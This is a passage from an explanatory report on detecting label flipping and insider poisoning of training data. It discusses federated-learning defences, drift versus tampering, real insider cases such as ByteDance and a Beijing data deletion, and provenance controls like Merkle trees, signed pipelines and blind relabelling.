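*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) first tested a method that asks each site how accurate the shared model is on that site's labels and distrusts sites that report low accuracy. When CIFAR-10 was divided among 20 honest sites with severely skewed class shares, the method excluded 18.3 of them on average, and the final model's accuracy fell to 16.3%. With milder skew, it still excluded 16.

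The sites reported low accuracy because they had difficult classes. If the model gets 90% of common cases right and 50% of rare ones, an honest hospital where 10% of cases are rare should report 86%, and an honest hospital where 60% are rare should report 66%. AntiFLipper collects each site's class counts, estimates the model's accuracy on each class from all the reports, and compares each site's reported accuracy with the accuracy expected for its class mix. It also checks whether the final layer of a site's update points in an unusual direction.

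The next table covers tests in which 8 of the 20 sites swapped all their labels in pairs. LFighter groups updates into clusters and discards the cluster that looks malicious. FLTrust compares updates with those of a model trained on 100 clean images.

| Defence | Attackers excluded, moderate skew | Honest sites excluded, moderate skew | Attackers excluded, severe skew | Honest sites excluded, severe skew |
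|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFighter | 46% | 8% | 21% | 28% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 44% | 58% | 53% |
| AntiFLipper, truthful reports | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| AntiFLipper, faked reports | 100% | 0% | 4% | 6% |

Under severe skew, LFighter was more likely to exclude an honest site than an attacker. AntiFLipper did very well at first, but when the attackers reported their accuracy on their original, correct labels, it caught 1 of 24 attackers over three runs. Rahman and colleagues trace this failure to the correction that AntiFLipper uses to protect honest sites. When a few attackers hold most of a class, the expected accuracy for that class is calculated mostly from their own reports, so those reports match it.

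An insider who can edit a hospital's labels but not its reporting software would be in the easier case, where the reports are truthful. Swapping every label is an extremely crude attack, however. When attackers changed a quarter of their labels under moderate skew, AntiFLipper still detected every attacker, but the final model was slightly less accurate than with no defence (72.1% against 73.6%) because the defence also discarded the attackers' correct labels.

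*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) used medical datasets with their real divisions between hospitals, which are small and uneven. One dataset covered heart patients at four hospitals, from Cleveland with 199 training records to Switzerland with 30. With no attacker, the robust rules that ignored hospital size gave Switzerland between 0.49 and 0.66 of its equal share of influence, while a median weighted by size gave it none. On skin images from six centres, the same kinds of unweighted rule instead reduced the influence of the largest centre, because its updates were the most unusual, and Multi-Krum completely ignored one honest centre. Centred clipping without size weights again performed best, with almost no loss of accuracy when everyone was honest.

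Malkani also separated the effect of an attack from the effect of losing a hospital's honest data, by training matching models without that hospital. When Cleveland or Hungary attacked, models trained with three unweighted robust rules lost 15 to 19 points of accuracy from the missing honest data and at most 2.6 from the attack. So under those rules, wrongly excluding a large honest hospital would reduce accuracy about as much as an attack by that hospital. The excluded hospital's patients may be affected most, since a model trained without Hungary was up to 34 points less accurate on Hungarian patients than one trained with Hungary's data.

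### An error that no rule can remove

Better rules can reduce these mistakes, but Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some error always remains. Their proof compares two situations that the server cannot distinguish.

Suppose ten hospitals are choosing one number in a shared model. For nine of them, the best value is 0. The tenth sends updates that fit a best value of 10. If the tenth hospital is honest and has unusual patients, the right answer for all ten is the average, 1. If it is malicious and is faking such patients, the right answer is 0. The server receives identical updates in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer. The safest choice is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 either way. More training doesn't help, because the two cases produce the same updates in every round.

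In general, if a fraction δ of the sites differ from the rest by a distance D, the two right answers are δD apart, and any rule is off by at least δD/2 in one of the cases. Karimireddy and colleagues measure how much honest sites differ by ζ², the average squared distance between a site's gradient (the direction in which its data push the model) and the overall gradient. Here ζ² is roughly δD², so the squared error is at least about

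(δD/2)² = δζ²/4

The floor therefore rises with the fraction of malicious sites and with the differences between honest sites' data. It is zero if there are no attackers. It is also zero if all honest sites have the same data, because any site that differs must then be malicious.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe how to avoid the floor. If the model is flexible enough to fit every honest site's data, honest updates shrink towards zero during training, and an attacker whose updates stay large stands out. This may hold for large neural networks trained across sites that see different kinds of cases. It fails for the mining town if its X-rays look the same as those elsewhere but need different labels, because no single model can then be right at every hospital.

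Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider only attackers who change labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. These attackers can shift the model by only a limited amount, whereas a Byzantine attacker can send an update of any size. Peng and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can eliminate the resulting error entirely, and that the plain average comes within a constant factor of the minimum when honest sites differ about as much as wrong labels can move an update. In their tests with ten sites, one of them poisoned, the plain average was the best rule when each site held one class, though it still did worse than with no attack. When a linear classifier was trained on evenly mixed data, the plain average was clearly the worst rule. A 2026 review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*,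 mentions similar evidence that averaging can dilute wrong labels.

### When one site holds most of a rare class

Other sites can dilute an insider's wrong labels only if they have correct examples of the same class. Suppose ten hospitals have 100 cases of a rare disease between them, and 90 are at one specialist centre. An insider there who mislabels 45 cases controls only one site in ten but corrupts 45% of all the cases, and the other nine hospitals can contribute only ten correctly labelled cases to offset them.

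If the server excludes the centre, the model has only ten cases to learn from. Training on those might be better than training on 55 correct labels mixed with 45 wrong ones. But if the centre is honest and its updates look strange only because it sees so many cases of the disease, excluding it discards 90 correct cases out of 100. Someone at the centre could check the labels by re-examining a few dozen patients, but the server has only the updates.

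## Deployed systems: how class proportions change honestly, and what tampering has been recorded

A team that notices a change in class shares usually has to respond before anyone can re-examine the patients or reread the disputes. Official advice suggests looking at how fast the change happened instead. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners (2025), a group of security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advise operators of AI systems that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to be the work of an attacker.

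### Why attackers might be abrupt

The agencies reason that drift ordinarily begins with small losses of performance, which grow if nobody updates the model, whereas attackers often want to make large, quick changes to a model's behaviour. That description of attackers fits many outsiders well. In one attack the agencies discuss, someone edits Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that false text enters the snapshot before other editors can remove it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Such attackers have to act quickly because they soon lose control of the text, and the agencies recommend that data collectors make them keep control of it for longer.

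An insider has no such deadline. Someone who relabels 60 more frauds in every batch, as in the earlier example of slow poisoning, produces the kind of change that the advice treats as drift. Mistaking it for drift would be serious, because the agencies' main remedy for drift is to retrain regularly on the latest data, which at the bank would contain the wrong labels.

Honest changes can also be sudden. The agencies' list of causes of drift includes a data supplier switching distances from miles to kilometres and a merger changing how employees use a company's data.

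### What COVID-19 did to a hospital's X-rays

The agencies cite a study in which the honest change was sudden. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, took between 2016 and 2020. In March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs became much more frequent, while patients with other diseases stayed away because of public health rules. Both changes were obvious to radiologists.

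Kore and colleagues checked whether the change would show up in the performance of a classifier for 14 conditions. They measured performance by AUROC, which for each condition is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. The average AUROC stayed roughly stable through the first wave, but a drift detector that used both the images and the classifier's outputs detected the start and end of the wave after a delay.

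The agencies suggest watching accuracy and performance for signs of drift or attack, but at this hospital the most common performance measure showed almost nothing. Kore and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since the measure combines many conditions and several kinds of error. There is a simpler reason as well. If s(x) is the classifier's score, then for one condition

AUROC = P(s(x₁) > s(x₀))

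where x₁ comes from p(x|diseased) and x₀ from p(x|healthy). The class share p(y) does not appear, so pure label shift cannot change the AUROC, however large it is. Neither can random deletion.

Relabelling does change the AUROC, but only slightly. Suppose the bank's trusted classifier has an AUROC of 0.98. After the insider relabels 500 frauds at random, about 0.5% of the "legitimate" payments are really frauds, and the classifier ranks a labelled fraud above one of these only half the time. The measured AUROC is then 0.995 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.5, or about 0.978, and few teams would investigate a fall of 0.002.

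Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraud, depends on the class share. When fraud declines from 2% to 1.5% of payments, the same classifier's precision falls from 65% to 58%. Kore and colleagues found that measures for individual conditions were the most likely to change under drift, but they warn that tracking all of them is noisy and tiring for staff.

The monitoring method also affects how sudden a change appears. Kore and colleagues compared samples of 500 images from separate 30-day periods, and lengthened the periods when too few patients came in. Averaging over a period makes a sudden change look gradual. If the bank's fraud share dropped from 2% to 1.5% overnight, a 30-day moving average would fall by about 0.017 percentage points a day for a month, though the drop would look abrupt in the daily counts.

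### Counting patients instead of comparing pictures

Kore and colleagues also made artificial changes by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. Their combined detector picked up the change once extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the new sample, but extra patients over 65 had to make up 30%. Young patients were 6% of the original population and older ones 62%, so the first change almost doubled the younger group. Other groups did not follow the same pattern, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference.

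Sample size also mattered. With 4,000 images, the detector's result became significant only after a 40% increase in male patients. The result was never close to significant with 500 images, even though the researchers tested artificial changes of up to 50%. If half of the original patients were men, a 50% increase would make the new sample 75% male. Simply counting the men in two samples of 500 would reveal a difference of about eight standard errors.

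Counting is therefore much more sensitive than comparing images when the attribute has been recorded. Class labels are recorded, so a hospital can detect a change in their proportions with far fewer records than Kore and colleagues' detector needed. But the count is only as trustworthy as the labels, and an insider who can change the labels may have no way to alter the images.

### Changes that take effect on a date

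Some of the most abrupt honest changes in class proportions are administrative. On 1 October 2015, US hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to about 70,000. A research team that defines "pneumonia" by a list of codes has to translate that list into the new codes. If the translation leaves out a few of them, the pneumonia class shrinks overnight even though the patient population hasn't changed.

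New labelling instructions work in the same way, and when software assigns the labels, an update can change thousands of them at once. Kore and colleagues got their labels from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and they point out that drift can affect such a program even if nobody updates it. For example, earlier research found that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, so an increase in those patients might lead the program to assign different labels.

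Class proportions can also change abruptly when a team merges a public data collection with its own data. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models, notes that three widely used public collections differ in both their patients and their labelling methods.

The recorded share of fraud can also fall suddenly because customers take time to notice fraud. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's 100,000 payments are fraudulent, but customers have disputed only 1,500 of them when the team closes the batch. If the team treats every undisputed payment as legitimate, 500 frauds are labelled legitimate, and the dataset is the same as if an insider had relabelled them.

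The team can test this explanation by waiting. Late disputes will bring the count back towards 2,000, while an insider's wrong labels will remain unless somebody corrects them. The team can also compare batches at the same age, for instance 60 days after the last payment, so that a batch doesn't look low merely because it is recent.

A rule change that coincides with a shift in class proportions is helpful evidence of an honest cause, but it doesn't rule out tampering. An insider who knows that a new labelling guide takes effect on Monday can relabel 200 frauds that week and let colleagues blame the guide. To separate the guide's effect from the insider's, investigators have to apply the new guide to a sample of old cases and estimate how large a change it should have caused.

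### Malware counts and how people collect files

The malware experiments that Yang and colleagues used to test attacks on drift detectors, described earlier, also show how collection methods can create an apparent change in class proportions. The table gives the composition of their two datasets before rebalancing.

| Dataset | Period | Malicious | Harmless | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
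| Bodmas, first training set | January 2007 to September 2019 | 4,741 | 17,565 | 21.3% |
| Bodmas, later files | November 2019 | 2,494 | 3,718 | 40.1% |
| Androzoo, first training set | January to December 2019 | 4,542 | 40,947 | 10.0% |
| Androzoo, later files | February 2020 | 406 | 3,697 | 9.9% |

In Bodmas, which contains Windows programs, the malicious share almost doubles between the earlier set and the later one, which begins only a month after the first ends. The difference is about 28 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. Anyone who applied the agencies' rule to these two shares would suspect an attack.

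But the first row pools almost 13 years of files, and the second covers one month. If files from the older years were mostly harmless, the pooled share of malware would be low even if the mix of new files had never changed. At the November ratio, 4,741 malicious files would come with about 7,070 harmless ones. The pooled set has 17,565 harmless files, so about 10,500 extra harmless files from the early years would explain the whole difference. Monthly counts would show whether this happened. The two totals alone are not evidence that malware became more common or that anyone tampered with the data.

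In the Androzoo dataset of Android apps, by contrast, the malicious share is almost exactly one in ten in both periods, and the difference between them is well within chance. Shares this steady and this round suggest that the collectors chose them. If so, the data cannot show whether Android malware became more or less common, and monitoring the share would only check whether the collectors had kept to their target.

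Before training their first models, Yang and colleagues also duplicated malicious files at random to balance the classes. With equal classes, each malicious Android app appears about nine times on average. If an insider relabelled one of these apps before balancing, the malicious class would lose about nine copies of it, and extra copies of other malicious apps would take their place. The classes would still be equal, so counting them after balancing would not reveal the change. Teams that rebalance their data should count the classes first.

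### What rarity does to an alarm

Honest changes are so common that most alarms from even a good test for tampering will be false. Suppose 1 in 1,000 changes in class composition is malicious, and a test catches 90% of malicious changes and gives a false alarm for 5% of honest ones. These numbers are illustrative, since the true share of malicious changes is unknown. Out of 100,000 changes, 100 are malicious and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 honest changes, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are attacks.

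The calculation is easier to adapt in the form of odds:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

Here the test multiplies the odds by 90/5 = 18, from 1:999 before the alarm to 18:999 after it. The next table shows how the result depends on the two inputs a bank is least likely to know.

| Malicious share of changes | Alarms that are attacks, 5% false alarms | Alarms that are attacks, 0.5% false alarms |
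|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 65% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 95% |

The last row might apply once a team has other reasons to suspect someone, such as a threat or an unexplained login. The same alarm then deserves much more weight than in routine monitoring.

The records alone cannot distinguish random deletion from an honest decline, so the multiplier is 1 and an alarm is no evidence of tampering. If 1 in 1,000 declines is caused by malicious deletion, 1 in 1,000 alarms will be too.

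The same formula applies to the advice about speed. Suppose that every attack is abrupt, which is the assumption most favourable to the advice, and that only 1% of honest changes are. Abruptness then multiplies the odds of an attack by 100, but an abrupt change still has only a 9% chance of being one. That chance would exceed 50% only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 honest changes were abrupt, which is very hard to believe because new codes, new labelling guides, mergers and late disputes can all cause abrupt changes.

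The agencies may have meant the weaker claim that an abrupt change should raise more suspicion than a gradual one. That is reasonable where attackers tend to make abrupt changes, as outsiders with brief access probably do. It is a reason for a team to look at sudden changes first, but not to stop looking at slow ones.

A test whose alarms are false 98% of the time can still be useful if checking each alarm takes little work. A team with 100 changes a year would get about five false alarms a year, and could read 50 of the affected records each time. An alarm alone would not justify accusing a colleague. A second test helps less than it seems to, because an honest change in the labelling rules will set off every test that compares labels with features.

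### Spammers who relabelled email

Attackers have tried to change the labels used to train Gmail's spam filter. Users can report a message as spam or not spam, and Google uses these reports to train the filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), drawing on his work on abuse prevention at Google, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as not spam. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

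This was label flipping by outsiders, using a feature open to everyone. Bursztein doesn't say how Google identified each attempt or whether any made the filter worse. He recommends limiting the share of training data that can come from a small group of users or IP addresses, and comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic before launch.

The case fits the agencies' description of an abrupt attack, but an honest event could also cause a burst of "not spam" reports. If Gmail wrongly blocked a popular newsletter, thousands of readers might mark it "not spam" on the same morning. The spammers' reports probably differ from honest ones in who sent them and which messages they concern, but the class counts don't show either.

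Looking for concentrated sources works less well inside an organisation. An ordinary Gmail user supplies a tiny fraction of all reports, so a small group that supplies many of them stands out. If ten analysts label all the bank's disputes, each legitimately supplies about 10% of the labels.

Bursztein warns that the person who gains from manipulated feedback isn't necessarily responsible for it, because attackers have boosted other people's legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users penalised. At the bank, a run of wrong labels that favours one shop does not prove that the shop had an accomplice, and an insider might relabel records from a colleague's account.

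### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging a research project. In a statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of one team but had not affected the company's commercial projects or large language models. *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (The Star, 2024) reports that the company then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

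Both sides agree that the intern interfered, but they disagree about how much. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a Chinese news report that compares the two accounts, the intern admits to stopping or freezing a colleague's programs about five times in ten days, out of anger at how that colleague treated others. Former colleagues say the sabotage lasted four months and affected two projects. A court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

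According to the intern's colleagues, training runs kept failing on a few machines from May to July 2024, and they could not tell whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code was to blame. On 30 July, while examining one machine, they happened to find alterations in the code that feeds data to the model. Login records showed that only the intern and the people responsible for the machine had used it. The next day they found what they describe as sabotage scripts in the intern's directory.

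虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) gives more detailed allegations but cautions that they come from one side and that the intern had not publicly answered them. In the two that concern data, the colleagues allege that somebody corrupted stored text features, the numbers that represent image captions, in a way that left the routine statistics looking normal, and that a change to the data-loading code meant the model was trained on some records many times and on others not at all.

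If the second allegation is true, the code changed the effective composition of the training data without altering the files, much like the batch attacks by Shumailov et al. But the colleagues describe the repetition as haphazard and do not allege that it favoured any class. Only interference with training runs has been confirmed, and no part of the case concerns labels.

The alleged sabotage was also far from abrupt in the agencies' sense. The colleagues said that it caused occasional failures over several months that looked like unreliable hardware, and that the intern attended the meetings where they discussed what to check next. An insider who relabelled data could learn in the same way which explanations the team was considering.

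### An engineer who deleted training data

*北京首例破坏人工智能模型刑事案件终审 工程师犯破坏计算机信息系统罪被判刑* (张 and 张, 2026), a court report for the newspaper Legal Daily, describes a criminal case in Beijing against an engineer at a technology company. In September 2024, the engineer opened another department's folder and ran a command that deletes everything without asking for confirmation. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff noticed the problem, traced it to the engineer's computer and stopped it. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes of models and training data. The company needed almost 20 days to recover most of them.

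The deletion could not have been mistaken for drift, and it did not single out any class. The engineer's intention was disputed, however, because he insisted that he had believed the folder was abandoned. From his chat messages with an outside acquaintance, for whom he had been secretly using the company's computers, prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for that work. The courts sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan.

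According to prosecutors, the engineer wanted disk space and had no interest in making the company's models worse. His act was deliberate and destructive, but it wasn't data poisoning. If he had deleted only a few thousand records of one class for the same reason, the deletion could have affected a model just as an attack would, and investigators could have told the two apart only from the chat messages.

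In both insider cases, colleagues identified the person from traces on computers. Statistical tests on the training data did not provide the decisive evidence in either case.

### Why few cases come to light

None of these cases involved an insider who changed labels or class shares to harm a classifier. Even if no such case were on public record, that would be weak evidence that such attacks do not occur, because several things must happen before the public hears of one.

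Suppose victims notice 20% of attacks, establish that somebody acted on purpose in 30% of those, and make 10% of the established cases public. These rates are guesses, but none is extreme. The public would then learn of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6% of attacks. With 100 attacks, there would be a 55% chance of no public case. With about 500, there would be a 95% chance of at least one.

The known cases suggest that companies are reluctant to publicise tampering. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024, but the story spread in October, after rumours circulated widely on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024). Some posts put the damage at up to $10 million. A company that finds a few hundred wrong labels has little reason to invite such attention when it can correct them and retrain.

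Public cases are also likely to be the crude ones. If half of all attacks were abrupt and half were slow, and victims discovered 50% of the abrupt attacks but 5% of the slow ones, about 91% of discovered attacks would be abrupt. An agency that relied on victims' reports would conclude that attacks are nearly always abrupt. This may partly explain why the advice about speed seems plausible to people who investigate incidents.

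Surveys can reach companies that would never publish an incident, but they too miss attacks that nobody recognised. A team that mistook relabelling for an ordinary fall in fraud would truthfully answer that it had never been attacked. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, and more of them named poisoning than any other attack as the one that would hurt them most. Yet 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced and attacks they feared.

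## Records of who changed what: logs, signatures and independent relabelling

Random deletion and a real decline in fraud can leave identical datasets, but an older copy of the data can show which happened. If an insider deleted 508 frauds on Monday night, Monday's copy contains them and Tuesday's does not, whereas if fraud declined, no copy ever contained them. This check works only if the insider could not alter the older copy and somebody compares the two.

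### How one changed label changes a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 standard. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. A team that stores the hash of its training data can recompute it later to check whether the data have changed.

A single hash gives only a yes or no. As Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, point out, it does not distinguish one flipped label from a wholesale replacement. A Merkle tree gives more detail by hashing each record separately, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. Dahme proposes such a tree for the vehicle recordings, in which each record's hash, or leaf, covers its label as well as its content:

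leaf = SHA-256(identifier, label, hash of the recording, hash of its features)

The next table shows a tree for four payments, with three-digit numbers in place of real hashes. The leaf values are invented. Each parent value is the last three digits of 3 times the left child plus 7 times the right child.

| Part of the tree | Original | After payment 3 changes from "fraud" to "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
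| Payment 1 | 412 | 412 |
| Payment 2 | 087 | 087 |
| Payment 3 | 655 | 918 |
| Payment 4 | 230 | 230 |
| Payments 1 and 2 combined | 845 | 845 |
| Payments 3 and 4 combined | 575 | 364 |
| Root | 560 | 083 |

Anyone with the original root can see that the data changed, and anyone who also has the rest of the original tree can trace the mismatch to payment 3 without looking at payments 1 and 2. With three-digit hashes, an insider could easily find a second edit that restores the root to 560, but with 256-bit hashes that search is infeasible.

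The tree also provides a short receipt for each record. To prove that the original dataset contained payment 3 with a fraud label, an analyst needs only that record and the hashes 230 and 845, from which anyone can recompute the root. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the number of hashes in a receipt grows with the logarithm of the number of records. A receipt for one of 100,000 payments therefore contains 17 hashes.

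Deletions can be hard to locate. Ali and Cassioli built a tree that identifies which cell in a table changed, and in their tests it found every altered value. But the tree's leaves include the row number, so when they deleted one row from a 20-row table, the system flagged 11 to 15 rows in each column. Dahme's leaves use a record identifier instead, so comparing the old and new lists of leaves should show which records are missing.

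Ali and Cassioli's program runs quickly. It took about one second for 800 rows of ten columns, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of rows. At that rate, it would process the bank's 100,000 payments in about two minutes.

### Signatures and append-only logs

Hashes do not identify who made a change, and ordinary edit histories can name the wrong person. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, records whatever author name the user enters. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, describe a 2021 attack in which somebody added malicious code to the PHP programming language under the names of legitimate contributors.

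A digital signature makes this kind of impersonation much harder. The signer uses a private key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners advise organisations to sign the original data and have the person who makes each revision sign it. They also recommend an append-only ledger, which stores an updated record as a new entry and keeps the old one.

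One way to protect such a ledger is to include in each entry's hash the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Anyone who alters an old entry must recompute every later hash. An administrator with full control of the ledger could do that, so someone outside the team has to keep a copy of the latest hash. The bank could send it to its auditors every evening. Ali and Cassioli publish the root on a public blockchain for the same reason.

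Dahme combines these tools in a pipeline. Each stage signs its output, and the next stage checks the signature before using the data. Before training, the program recomputes the Merkle root and stops if the root does not match the signed one. The agencies similarly advise aborting the training run and auditing the whole database for changes if it fails its certificate check.

The agencies accept that an organisation may sometimes need to delete material that is no longer relevant. An insider could present the removal of 508 frauds as a routine clean-up. A ledger that keeps the hash, class and date of every deleted record would show that the clean-up had removed a quarter of the frauds and almost nothing else.

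The team also needs evidence that the model was trained on the signed data and not another file. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that records the history of data and models through a pipeline, using public logs and hardware that limits unauthorised access. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a method for proving that a training run did or did not use particular data. It describes earlier cryptographic proofs of training as requiring a lot of computation, with some restricted to tiny models.

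### What a valid signature leaves open

All of these tools show only that data have not changed since somebody signed them, not that the labels were right at the time. If the bank's insider relabels 500 frauds and then signs the file as part of the job, every later check will pass.

Dahme lists signed pipelines and hashed label files as controls that detect label flipping. They can detect flips made after signing, but a compromised annotation vendor, one of the attackers Dahme considers, could sign its own wrong labels. The claim that the pipeline "eliminates the trust assumptions" behind the attacks is therefore too strong. Ali and Cassioli are more careful. They state that their system covers changes made after the owner has published the root, and they leave malicious owners to future work.

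The same problem affects early deletions. If the insider's import code drops fraud cases before anyone signs the data, no signed version will contain them. The bank can still compare the dataset with the ledger it uses to move money, which the fraud team cannot edit. A hospital might compare its images with appointment records, but many datasets have no separate record to check against.

Signed revisions still make an attack riskier for an authorised insider, because the 500 changes carry their signature and the ledger keeps the old labels. The team can find the changes, reverse them and ask for an explanation. But the signature shows only which key was used, and a colleague may have borrowed or stolen that key.

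### A police department that logged its edits

A dispute over crime statistics in Washington, D.C., shows that an edit log achieves little if nobody reads it. Police officers label each incident with an offence, and the totals for nine offences appear in public crime figures. The question was whether crime had fallen or somebody had changed the labels. This was the same question as at the bank, although no classifier was involved.

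*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, 2026) found that the police department's records system logged who opened and edited each report, but no unit routinely reviewed the logs. Authorised users could change the offence on an approved report without a second approval, and the system did not notify the officer who wrote it. An independent unit used to check each classification against the written account and could send reports back. The department closed the unit around 2013 and did not replace it.

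An internal police investigation later counted changes by individual officers. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one commander had reclassified 157 offences and said he or she did so for accuracy. Investigators found that a captain had downgraded 360 thefts to a lesser offence left out of the daily public figures. The captain admitted this was improper and blamed pressure from senior officers. Investigators could not have told these two explanations apart from the counts alone.

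By July 2026, eleven officers were on administrative leave, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), and neither the inspector general nor federal prosecutors had found grounds for criminal charges. Newsday (2026) notes that the inspector general's report did not indicate fraud or intent. The inspector general examined the department's controls and did not try to establish whether particular officers' reports were accurate.

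### Controls on people who are allowed to make changes

Since an authorised person can sign a bad change, somebody else has to check the content.

Two-person approval requires a colleague to confirm each change before it takes effect. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes two-party review as part of the highest level of SLSA, a framework for securing software. Even careless reviewers would make the bank's attack risky. If a reviewer notices 5% of wrong changes, 500 relabelled frauds will produce about 25 rejections, all for errors in the same direction. But somebody has to count the rejections, because each error looks like an ordinary mistake on its own. The Washington police did not track them systematically.

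If analysts correct 3,000 labels in a batch and each approval takes three minutes, reviewing them all adds 150 hours of work. The bank could avoid most of that by reviewing only changes that remove a fraud label. Reviewers of filtering code should see how many records of each class a new rule would delete, since the code itself may look harmless. Two colleagues who collude can defeat any of these checks.

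If different people control labelling, resampling and the test set, an insider who mislabels frauds cannot also alter the test data to hide the model's errors. Separating these duties requires extra staff and slows the work, and a team of three may be unable to do it at all. People who label records also shouldn't be judged by the resulting totals. The inspector general cites research finding that officers have an incentive to influence crime figures when the same figures measure their performance.

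The bank could test its analysts directly by secretly adding payments with known labels to each analyst's queue. Suppose an honest analyst misses 10% of frauds, while an insider also deliberately mislabels a quarter of the frauds they recognise and so misses 32.5%. If the bank hides 40 known frauds in each queue and investigates anyone who misses eight or more, it will catch about 97% of such insiders and wrongly suspect about 4% of honest analysts. The test payments must look like ordinary work, and analysts may recognise them if the bank uses them too often. They also can't detect an insider who labels honestly and edits the file afterwards.

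### Blind relabelling

Blind relabelling can reveal label changes made at any stage, as long as the record still exists. A reviewer outside the insider's team labels a sample of records without seeing the existing labels, and the investigator then compares the two sets of labels. Hiding the existing labels matters because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen.

After the insider's relabelling, about 0.5% of the payments marked legitimate are really frauds, so a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five. The chance that it contains none is 0.6%, so the sample will almost certainly show that something is wrong. But it gives a poor estimate of how many payments are mislabelled, because finding five is consistent with anything from about 160 to 1,150 in the whole batch.

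The investigator can find wrong labels much faster by starting with payments that look like fraud. The bank's trusted classifier flags 1,430 payments labelled "legitimate", and 450 of them are relabelled frauds. The figures in the table are for a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

| | Random sample of "legitimate" payments | Sample of those the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are really fraud | 0.5% | 31% |
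| Payments to check to find five frauds, on average | 985 | 16 |
| Payments to check for a 99% chance of finding at least one | 905 | 13 |

Reviewers' mistakes also matter less in a targeted check. If a reviewer wrongly calls 1% of legitimate payments fraud, a random sample of 1,000 will produce about ten false discoveries alongside the five real ones, and another person will have to check all of them. In a sample of 100 flagged payments, even a reviewer with a 5% error rate would produce only about three false discoveries alongside 31 real frauds.

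But the targeted check finds nothing if the insider relabelled only frauds that the classifier misses, and it can't estimate how many labels are wrong in the whole dataset. The bank should use both kinds of sample. It should also relabel some payments from before the suspected tampering, because honest analysts make mistakes too and only an increase in the error rate would be suspicious.

To detect deletions, the investigator still needs an older version or an outside list of payments.

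### How many organisations keep such records

Public evidence on signing mostly concerns software, which is only a rough guide to practice with datasets. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, examined 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to code) and found that 17.59% were signed, mostly by platforms on their users' behalf. Two shared keys accounted for 95.9% of all links between authors and keys, and only 0.74% of authors had a personal signing key. A platform's signature is weaker evidence of which insider made a change than a personal one, because the platform may have misidentified the user.

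Sharma and Kancherla found that about 10% of changes in 60 popular projects had a verified signature, excluding changes made by bots or through GitHub's website, which signs automatically. The rate was 28.35% in security projects and 2.55% in machine-learning projects. They suggest that developers may not know about signing, may find it complicated to set up or may struggle to manage keys on several computers.

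People may not check signatures even where they exist. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but checking the signatures on download is still a manual step.

Companies also disclose little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average transparency score of major AI developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the areas where companies were least open. Companies may keep detailed records that they don't publish, so these scores are weak evidence about what an internal investigator would find.

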